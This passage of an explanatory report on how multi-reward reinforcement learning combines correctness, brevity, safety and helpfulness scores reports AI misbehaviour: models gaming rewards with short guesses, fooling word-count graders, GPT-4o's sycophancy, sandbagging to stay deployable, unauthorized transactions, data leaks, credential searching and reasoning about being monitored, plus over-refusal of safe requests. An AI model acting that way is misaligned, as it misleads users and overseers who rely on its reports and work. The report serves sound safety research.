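| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| GRPO, accuracy weighted twice as heavily | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 | 80.05 |
| GDPO, equal fixed weights | 52.54 | 86.20 | 85.83 | 74.86 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

A reader who sees only the last column would choose a model trained with fixed weights, although all three such models are less accurate than the untrained one. The model trained with adaptive weights has the lowest overall score of the trained models but is the only one whose accuracy improved. Doubling the relative weight on accuracy didn't solve the problem, because a short, well-formatted wrong answer then scores the same as a correct answer that breaks both other rules.

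The damage depends on the model and the rewards. Training with equal fixed weights raised the accuracy of another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 8.5 to 15.9 per cent. When Yuan and colleagues trained on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to improve together, fixed and adaptive weights gave almost the same results.

### Weights that follow the weakest reward

Yuan and colleagues' adaptive method raises the weight of a reward that lags behind the others, varies widely or has stopped improving. It multiplies three signals, one for each condition, and rescales the results so that the weights average 1. The signal for lagging is

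$$S_i = \ln\!\big(1 + e^{\,5(\bar{\mu} - \mu_i)}\big)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the recent average of reward $i$ and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average across all the rewards. Suppose accuracy is 0.09 and the other two rewards are both 0.94, roughly as they were at step 40. Using this signal alone, accuracy would get a weight of 2.61 and the others 0.20 each. A correct answer that breaks both other rules would then score 2.61, and a short, well-formatted wrong one 0.39.

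Supervisors can read the history of the weights, as they can with a multiplier. However, the weights change according to how the rewards compare with each other, so an auditor has no stated level to check. Totals from different steps also can't be compared, because the weights have changed.

The method also doesn't rank rewards by importance. It protected accuracy because accuracy lagged. If a model began with a nearly perfect safety score, the same rule would lower the weight on safety until the score began to drop.

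### When the easier reward wins

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to explain why training tends to favor the easier reward. The model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity. For each question, the policy can take a shortcut, make a serious attempt or do something that earns neither reward. The shortcut always earns the auxiliary reward and earns the primary one with probability $\eta$. The serious attempt earns both with probability $\eta$. Otherwise, it earns either the primary reward alone, with probability $\rho$, or nothing.

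If $f$ is the rule that combines the two rewards, the shortcut's average advantage over the serious attempt is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and a plain sum, the shortcut earns 1.10 on average and the serious attempt earns 1.01. The shortcut is correct 10 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the serious attempt, but its total is higher because it always gets its easy point.

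Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update eventually moves all probability to the shortcut, whatever the starting policy. This holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike, gives credit for earning either one alone and gives at least as much for earning both. The result also requires that serious attempts sometimes fail and that the shortcut does not always earn both rewards. In one calculation, the policy began with 45 per cent serious attempts and 5 per cent shortcuts. Serious attempts became more common at first, but the shortcut reached 99 per cent after about 10,000 updates.

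Part of this result is unsurprising, because the shortcut has the higher total reward and training maximizes the reward the developer specified. The obvious fix is to give brevity a smaller weight. With an exact version of reinforcement learning, this works whenever the brevity weight is less than $\rho$ times the correctness weight.

Lowering the brevity weight works less well on hard questions under GRPO. If all four answers in a group are wrong and only one is short, the short answer gets a credit of 1.5 whether the brevity weight is 1 or 0.001. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks in proportion to the weight. In Li and colleagues' calculations, a brevity weight of 0.001 still led to the shortcut when serious attempts succeeded one time in five and no answer could earn both rewards.

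*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this explanation. The researchers rewarded correct answers for being brief and, in some runs, also penalized wrong answers for being long. In every run with the penalty, the reasoning collapsed in length and accuracy fell, even when the penalty was 30 times weaker than the signal on correct answers.

Li and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen3-4B with hard maths problems and a reward for answers under 200 tokens. The score, pass@4, is the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct:

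| Training | pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity | 0.220 | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Each reward normalized separately | 0.217 | 9 |
| Multiplier with a required level of brevity | 0.222 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 0.581 | 175 |

The untrained model scored so low partly because the researchers cut answers off at 512 tokens, so the fair comparison is with training on correctness alone. Short correct answers were possible, but most methods led the model to guess without showing any work. For example, when asked for the remainder of $46^{925}$ divided by 21, a smaller model trained on correctness alone answered correctly, 4, in 205 tokens, while the version trained on the summed reward answered "1" in eight tokens.

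The same thing happened when Qwen3-4B was trained to write computer programs with a reward for speed added to the reward for correctness. Its pass@4 was 0.459 before training, 0.593 after training on correctness alone and 0.350 after training on the sum. The model had learned to write fast programs that gave wrong results.

### Why a limit did not prevent the collapse

Two of the failed methods in the table kept the rewards separate during optimization. One normalized each reward individually, much as GDPO does. The other used a multiplier and a stated level, so its failure appears to contradict the case for limits.

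The choice of limit explains the result. Li and colleagues adapted the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, requiring at least half of the answers to be short but setting no minimum for correctness. The training reward was correctness plus $\nu$ times brevity. The multiplier $\nu$ started at 0.5 and rose while fewer than half of the answers were short. Once every answer was short, brevity was 0.5 above its required level. With a step size of 0.05, the multiplier then fell by 0.025 per update and reached zero within about 20 updates.

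After that, the model trained on correctness alone but did not recover, probably because its answers were by then only about nine tokens long. GRPO could reinforce lucky guesses over unlucky ones, but not careful working that the model had stopped producing.

A supervisor who looked only at the limit and the multiplier would have thought the run was healthy, because the model met the requirement and the multiplier was zero. Only the correctness curve showed the damage. In the delivery car example, this is like the company requiring half of all trips to be fast but setting no limit on collisions.

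*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes the opposite choice. The researchers trained models to answer school maths problems as briefly as possible while meeting required levels for correctness, format and whole-number answers. A 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7 per cent of answers right, compared with 76.8 per cent under GDPO, though its answers were about twice as long. Setting a required level for the primary goal can therefore protect it.

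The order of the calculation matters too. When the researchers kept the limits but added the signals before normalizing them, correctness was only 73.1 per cent. In that version, the effective multiplier on a cost is

$$\tilde{\lambda}_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\text{spread of cost } k \text{ in the group}}{\text{spread of the total in the group}}$$

A cost that varies little within a group has little effect even if its multiplier is large, and changing one multiplier changes the effective strength of all the others. The logged multiplier therefore does not show how strongly training enforces a limit. Normalizing each signal before applying the multipliers avoids this distortion.

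Li and colleagues' brevity requirement did not cause a collapse in every case either. With two Llama models, the same method kept accuracy above 60 per cent, compared with 76.6 per cent for training on correctness alone.

### Credit for brevity only when the answer is correct

Li and colleagues' remedy, trust-anchored gating, makes one reward a condition for the others. With correctness as this "anchor", a wrong answer scores 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. Brevity cannot make up for a wrong answer, whatever its weight. They prove that, in the simple model, training with this gating always ends with serious attempts, as long as these sometimes succeed.

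On Qwen3-4B, gating reached a pass@4 of 0.581, and its answers were 44 per cent shorter than those from training on correctness alone. Gating also worked on programs, with a pass@4 of 0.595 and slightly faster code. With the Llama models and the brevity reward, however, gating did about as well as the multiplier method, with accuracy of 65.7 and 62.7 per cent.

The gate resembles a lexicographic order within a single answer, but training can still trade correctness for brevity across many answers. A policy that gives correct short answers 60 per cent of the time and otherwise fails averages a reward of 0.6, while one that always gives correct long answers averages 0.5. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the shortcut and the serious attempt are equally likely to earn both rewards. The trade-off may explain why gating still scored about five percentage points below training on correctness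 alone.

Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. When they lowered the weight on brevity to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers barely changed. When they gave the brevity reward only to correct answers, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO scored 57.7 per cent on AIME instead of 53.1 per cent. It had scored 55.4 per cent before training. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

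The training logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026) support the same conclusion. None of the four attempts based on GDPO beat a baseline that made the extra rewards conditional on correctness. The logs are weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons because one attempt ran out of memory and another was unstable.

Gating requires choosing one reward as the anchor. Li and colleagues automate the choice by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the model's behaviour least. They reason that an easily exploited reward pushes the model towards strange new behaviour. The method picked correctness in every test, but they acknowledge that a small change in behaviour does not guarantee that the reward matches what people want.

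### From format and length to safety costs

The auxiliary rewards in these experiments were mainly for format, length and speed, so applying the results to safety costs is an inference. Yuan and colleagues leave safety training to future work. The mechanism does not depend on what the rewards measure, but which behaviour dominates depends on which reward is easier to earn. A language model can reliably earn a harmlessness reward by refusing every request, so a plain sum might produce a useless model instead of a dangerous one.

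The closest direct test is a driving experiment in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The researchers trained a vision-language model to plan a car's path and compared equal weights with limits that required 99 per cent compliance on collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the right direction. These are results on difficult real scenes:

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stayed in drivable area | Progress along route |
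|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 83.6% |
| Equal weights, summed first | 89.1% | 62.5% | 96.8% |
| Equal weights, normalized separately | 90.8% | 66.1% | 95.4% |
| Limits, summed first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Limits, normalized separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 79.6% |

With equal weights, the car made more progress but left the drivable area and caused collisions more often than before training. Normalizing the channels separately recovered only a little of the lost safety. The limits helped much more, although no version reached 99 per cent on these scenes. When the researchers summed the signals first, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance stayed below the required level. The logged multiplier therefore made the limit look strongly enforced when it was not.

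*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, criticizes GDPO for treating safety as only one of five normalized channels. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots, normalizes the safety cost separately from the task reward and then applies a multiplier tied to a limit.

A developer who uses gating for safety has to choose the right anchor. If harmlessness is the anchor, a harmful answer scores 0, a refusal 0.5 and an answer that is both harmless and helpful 1. If helpfulness is the anchor, a helpful but harmful answer scores 0.5 and a refusal scores 0. Both versions have the same channels and could produce equally detailed logs, so an auditor also needs the rule that combines the channels. Li and colleagues' automatic method might choose the wrong anchor here, because a model trained only to be harmless could move a long way from its starting behaviour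 by learning to refuse everything.

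## How released language models combine their safety scores

Meta and OpenAI have published rules for combining safety and helpfulness scores when training chat models. Meta's rule for Llama 2 switches between the two scores, OpenAI's rule-based rewards add them, and OpenAI's later safe-completion training multiplies them. All three methods score safety separately but train on a single reward, so whether a helpful answer can make up for a violation depends on how the scores are combined.

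### Llama 2 switches between two scores

Meta's annotators compared pairs of answers under separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that one reward model would struggle with both goals, because it would have to pick the better answer and also distinguish harmless prompts from adversarial ones. Meta therefore trained two reward models, each of which scores answers from 0 to 1.

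During reinforcement learning, the safety score $R_s$ replaced the helpfulness score $R_h$ in two situations. Either Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or the answer's safety score was below 0.15:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta then rescaled the result and subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

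Helpfulness cannot offset a low safety score under this rule, because only one of the scores counts. The rule's weak point is its threshold of 0.15, which misses many unsafe answers. On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55 per cent of the unsafe answers fell below it. If the prompt has no tag, training rewards the unsafe answers that the threshold misses for helpfulness alone. How often that happened depends on how well the tags covered risky prompts.

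The rule can also rank an unsafe answer above a safe one. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.10 gets 0.10. This happens because the rule compares one answer's safety with the other's helpfulness as if both were on the same scale.

The two channels were also not fully separate. Meta included safety comparisons in the helpfulness model's training data, and that model scored the annotators' preferred answer higher in 62.8 per cent of safety comparisons, nearly as often as the safety model (64.5 per cent). The overlap probably made the rule safer, since the helpfulness model would have penalized some unsafe answers whose safety scores were above the threshold. But an auditor who saw the helpfulness score fall could not assume that the answers had become less useful.

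### Rule-based rewards add points for each rule

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method that OpenAI developed to reduce its reliance on human safety labels. It breaks a safety policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each one is true. It also combines propositions into classes that run from "ideal" to "disallowed content". The total reward is

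$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is the probability of a proposition or class, and $w_i$ is its weight.

To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each prompt. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with disallowed content. For each pair in which one answer should rank above the other, a fitting program minimizes

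$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

This is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Supervisors can read a reward built from written propositions more easily than a learned safety score, because they can see which proposition lowered an answer's score. Human preferences can hide odd choices that someone would have to write down if the reward used propositions. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries.

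The readable statements still depend on the language model that checks them. The largest model Mu and colleagues tried judged 93.6 per cent of the statements correctly, and the smallest 43.8 per cent.

They compared three ways of training a model about the size of GPT-4. People who knew the policy well judged the answers in the first two columns, and OpenAI's automated checks judged the last, which uses 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations:

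| Training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | No disallowed content, real unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human safety comparisons added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The rules slightly reduced safety but avoided most of the unnecessary refusals. The researchers needed to measure both, because their first model trained on human safety comparisons got a perfect safety score while refusing every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the training data for safe requests included a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers had to add more refusals marked as bad to get a usable baseline.

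OpenAI says in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. The content policy in the paper is a simplified example, so outsiders know the form of the reward but not the propositions and weights used for any released model.

### Safe-completion training multiplies the scores

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what it scores. Its earlier models learned to comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily that fails. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave detailed instructions for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but it refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

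Safe-completion training scores the answer instead. A safety score $s_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ fully complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe or definitive violation, and in between for borderline cases of low severity. A helpfulness score $h_i$, also from 0 to 1, is high if the answer either does what the user asked or offers good alternatives and a clear explanation. The reward is the product:

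$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

A bare refusal is safe but scores low on helpfulness, so a model cannot get a high reward by refusing everything. Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores works much like the gating that Li and colleagues tested on mathematics and programs, with safety as the anchor.

The paper describes the goal as maximizing helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but a product is not a limit. Taking logarithms shows the trade-off:

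$$\ln r_i = \ln h_i + \ln s_i$$

If the safety score halves and the helpfulness score doubles, the combined score stays the same. Higher helpfulness can compensate for lower safety unless the safety score is exactly zero. The formula also sets no maximum violation rate that an outsider could check the finished model against.

In a controlled experiment, OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models and found that safe-completions did better than refusal training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other model's in 30 per cent. GPT-5's failures were also milder than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's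 unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores. The controlled experiment replaced all of the refusal training, including the example answers the model learned from before reinforcement learning. A weighted sum of the same scores might have done as well, but Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues don't report that comparison.

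### One unsafe answer under each rule

Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's messages secretly. One answer gives full instructions for installing spyware and scores 0.01 for safety and 0.95 for helpfulness. Another refuses and suggests ways to raise the subject with the partner. It scores 0.98 for safety and 0.30 for helpfulness. A third is vaguer about the spyware but would still help someone spy, and it scores 0.50 for safety and 0.95 for helpfulness.

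Rule-based rewards use a different scale, so in this example the helpfulness model gives 4 points to each spyware answer and 1 to the refusal. The weights are ones that Mu and colleagues chose by hand in one experiment: +1 for an ideal answer, −1 for disallowed content and −1/3 for an undesired answer without disallowed content. The grader splits its probability for the vague answer evenly between the last two classes, so that answer scores −2/3. Mu and colleagues also tried weights ten times as large.

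| Rule | Spyware instructions | Refusal with suggestions | Vague spyware answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, tagged prompt | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2, untagged prompt | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Rule-based, weights of up to 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3.33 |
| Rule-based, weights of up to 10 | 4 − 10 = −6 | 1 + 10 = 11 | −2.67 |
| Safe-completion | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

Only the additive rule lets a higher helpfulness score offset the clear violation. With the smaller weights, the refusal scores two points higher on the rules but three points lower on helpfulness, so training favours the spyware instructions. With the larger weights, training would favour the instructions only if they scored more than 20 points higher on helpfulness. Fitting is meant to make the weights large enough to prevent violations from scoring higher overall, but it covers only the answers in the fitting data,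 and training may later find a violating answer whose lead in helpfulness is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

A higher price also has a cost. In Mu and colleagues' experiment on a smaller model, multiplying the hand-set weights by ten cut the share of answers with disallowed content from 3.8 to 1.4 per cent and raised the share of safe requests refused from 9.7 to 12.3 per cent. (These figures assume that the paper's table has two column headings swapped, as its text implies.)

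All of these methods have more trouble with the vague answer. Llama 2's rule ignores the vague answer's safety score if the prompt has no tag. Under safe-completion training, the vague answer scores higher than the refusal because its extra helpfulness outweighs its lower safety score. A safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.5 would score higher still, so the training encourages the model to look for better alternatives to offer.

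Like a sum, the product hides which score is low, so a supervisor still needs both scores in the log.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a change in rewards went wrong.

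OpenAI trains such updates with many reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. It often tests small changes separately and then combines them. This update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

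Changes that are harmless individually can together reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point less than a frank one on the primary signal, and each of two changes gives flattery an extra 0.6 points. The frank answer still leads by 0.4 with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 with both, even though the primary signal is unchanged. Laboratory studies of summed rewards found the same kind of reversal when easy points for format and length outweighed accuracy.

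OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the launch:

- **Offline tests:** results were generally good, including those on behaviour, but none of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy.
- **User trials:** the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers:** some said the model "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

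OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The decision had the same flaw as the reward, because good scores from users outweighed a weaker signal of the problem.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

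In its fuller account, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also committed to blocking a launch over issues such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement, which gives testers something close to a veto.

### Would a limit on sycophancy have caught it?

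A separate sycophancy score with a limit would probably have caught the problem if OpenAI had built one before the update, even if it had been used only as a launch test. Enforcing the limit during training might also have kept the update's benefits without the flattery, because a multiplier on the sycophancy penalty would have risen as user ratings pushed the model towards flattery.

A developer can set a limit only on something it measures. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had no sycophancy metric that could stop a launch. The primary reward signal discouraged flattery as a side effect, so developers had no separate sycophancy score to watch when that signal lost influence.

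OpenAI showed within months that it could measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying ones.

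Those are large improvements, but in the card's section on sycophancy, OpenAI gives neither a limit nor the weight on the new signal. If OpenAI adds the signal to the others with a fixed weight, a later combination of changes could outweigh it, as the April changes outweighed the primary signal. OpenAI also does not say in that section whether the same grader produced the training rewards and the test scores. If one grader produced both, the test may overstate the improvement, as happened when Lee and colleagues trained a model on an imperfect safety judge.

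Choosing the limit would be difficult too. A limit of 0.1 on this score would have failed the GPT-4o version that OpenAI used for comparison in August, more than three months after it withdrew the April update. OpenAI has not said how the April version would score, so a looser limit might have allowed it.

OpenAI's account leaves out most of what an auditor would want to know, including what the primary signal measured, how much weight each signal had before and after the update, whether training simply added the signals, and how large the user trials were. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part".

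It would be most useful to know whether the average score on the primary signal fell during training. If it fell, OpenAI's records already showed the problem, and someone only had to look at that score separately. If it stayed level, the primary signal measured flattery too weakly, and only a new score could have fixed the problem.

Outsiders had even less information at the time. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It later admitted that its release notes gave too little detail about the changes.

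### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the model GPT-6 Astra, attributes better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but does not say what those changes were. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions. Its sections on training, safe completions and alignment give no reward formula, weights or limits, and do not say whether OpenAI still multiplies helpfulness by safety. Anthropic, Google and other developers may disclose more or less than OpenAI.

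In the card, OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that training put no significant direct pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This matters for oversight because a model penalized for suspicious reasoning might learn to hide it.

The card discloses far more about how the finished model behaves, and it reports many kinds of misbehaviour separately. In simulated workplace tasks without special instructions about asking permission, Astra made unauthorized transactions in 6.8 per cent of the relevant tests, compared with 38.0 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It leaked data in 4.3 per cent, compared with 14.1 per cent for Sol.

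Reporting the figures separately also revealed a problem that a total would have hidden. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models and had an automated monitor flag misbehaviour. Less serious flags fell from 19.5 to 13.6 per cent of tasks, and the number of flags at the highest severity that occurred fell from 73 to 34. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

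These results show outsiders how Astra behaved in OpenAI's tests, but not what its training rewarded. That missing information matters more when a model reasons about its reward. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, and that it did so slightly more often as training went on. An auditor who knew the reward's components would have a better idea where to look for behaviour that scores well without serving the user.

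The card's health results give an idea of what fuller disclosure could look like. Long answers tend to score higher on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment. Any reader can work out the final score:

$$68.2 - 1.47 \times \frac{3185 - 2000}{500} \approx 64.7$$

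That is the figure OpenAI reports. The card lists the raw score, the length, the penalty and the total for this test, but it has no comparable breakdown of the reward used to train the model.

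## Confessions, committed plans and records made for auditors

Collision counters and cost models measure behaviour from the outside, so they miss whatever their designers did not think to measure. A language model may have information about its answer that no outside scorer has, for example that it used a trick to pass a programming test. Researchers have begun training models to report such information to the people who supervise them. The developer then has to decide whether a single reward should cover both the report and the answer.

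### A report with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of the reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a confession, after its answer. Training has four steps:

1. The model answers a request, and the usual reward scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message asks for a confession. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
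3. A separate reward model scores the confession for the completeness of the list, the accuracy of the assessment and the coverage of uncertainties.
4. Training applies the confession's reward only to the confession, so nothing in it can raise or lower the reward for the answer.

Rewarding confessions separately from answers is meant to remove the model's motive to hide cheating. Suppose an answer earns one point by cheating on a test. If the developer subtracted a point for admitting it, the penalty would cancel the gain, and training would favour silence. With separate rewards, the answer keeps its point and an honest confession earns another. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can collect a reward for turning itself in.

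Confessions therefore do not discourage cheating. OpenAI presents them as a way to monitor and diagnose bad behaviour, and developers still have to prevent that behaviour by other means.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence even when the count was wrong, which can fool a grader that doesn't count well. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

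But a model that can fool the grader of its answer might also fool the judge of its confession. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way to score well on a confession. They imagine a hard programming task where a genuine attempt passes the tests 10 per cent of the time and a hack passes 50 per cent of the time, so hacking earns more. Suppose lying about the hack would also fool the confession judge half the time. An honest confession can show exactly how the code cheats, and honesty earns more than lying if the judge accepts such evidence more than half the time.

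To test whether a separate reward keeps confessions honest, OpenAI used the same weak judge to score both answers and confessions. The answers' scores improved during training, while a stronger evaluator found that the answers were getting worse. The confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures. This is good evidence that a separate reward can keep one kind of output honest while another gets worse. However, the task was counting words, and a judge can easily check an admission about one sentence. Admissions about a long research project would be harder to check.

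### What the error rate leaves out

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so an auditor also needs the misbehaviour rate to work out what share of violations went unreported. The model would have failed to confess to a tenth of its violations if it misbehaved in 44 per cent of cases, and to two fifths if it misbehaved in 11 per cent.

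OpenAI says almost all the misses came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Confessions are therefore a poor way to find harm that the model does not recognize.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues published results from a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to state clearly that it had broken an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well.

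The exception was a test for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, in which the model is told that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50 per cent. Clear confessions became less common on this test after training. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but an auditor would want to know why the answers were wrong, because a model that fails tests to be deployed is a much more serious problem than one that makes mistakes.

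The argument that honesty is easier also weakens when a fault is subtle. Suppose the judge overlooks a missing admission 98 per cent of the time, but misunderstands and rejects an accurate one 10 per cent of the time. A model would then get full marks 98 per cent of the time by staying silent, but only 90 per cent of the time by admitting the fault. OpenAI's method does not require labels showing whether the model misbehaved, so a developer can use it on any training task. But without such labels, training cannot penalize an omission that the judge misses. A developer could partly fix this by including tasks with known faults.

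Barak and colleagues also tested whether confessions help an automated monitor. A monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the model's chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. The comparison put confessions at somewhat of a disadvantage because many of the tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, and being influenced in this way is not wrongdoing. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but leave out what nobody thought to ask. Confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought.

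False confessions are a problem too. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits it had not been trained to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself. It did so on 7 or 8 of the 40 questions about each trait, compared with at most one for two Qwen models. Some of Llama's admissions may have been partly true, because ordinary language models sometimes invent citations. Still, a supervisor should check an admission against the model's behaviour before acting on it.

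### Why a separate form is not enough

A developer could simply ask the model to fill in a structured record alongside its answer, without any special training. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested this in situations where a tool call was still pending, so the model lacked some of the data it needed. There were 100 such cases for each set of instructions:

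| Instructions | Answer omits the problem | Answer mentions it as a caveat | Answer flags it clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73 | 25 | 2 |
| "Be honest" added | 9 | 83 | 8 |
| Placebo record added | 78 | 18 | 4 |
| Test record added | 70 | 26 | 4 |

Adding a record made little difference to the answers, and the record mirrored them. A second channel adds little if it repeats the omissions of the first. Asking for honesty greatly reduced omissions, and it did not produce false alarms in matching cases where no data was missing. An automated judge sorted the answers, and its count of clear flags is unreliable, but the fall in omissions is far too large for that to matter.

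OpenAI's method rewards answers and confessions separately, but both rewards train the same network. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that honesty training could therefore, in theory, make the model worse at its tasks. Its alternative puts an "honest persona" in an adapter, a small add-on to the network that is switched off while the main model answers, so training the adapter cannot change those answers. This separates the two more cleanly than OpenAI's method does, and an auditor could be sure that adding the reporting system had not altered the behaviour under review.

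Honesty training can also affect topics it did not cover. *Split Personality Training* describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives. Li et al. (2026) report in *Spilling the Beans* that questioning these models detected hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The original model lied under the same questioning and scored 0.

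### A plan that the answer has to match

Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026), in *AUDITPLAN*, take the opposite approach and tie the answer's reward to the report. Their model writes a short plan before it answers. In the plan, it labels the request as benign, a jailbreak (an attempt to get harmful help) or an attempt to extract confidential instructions. It then states whether it will answer, refuse or deflect, and lists the constraints it will follow. The plan goes into a log, and users see only the answer.

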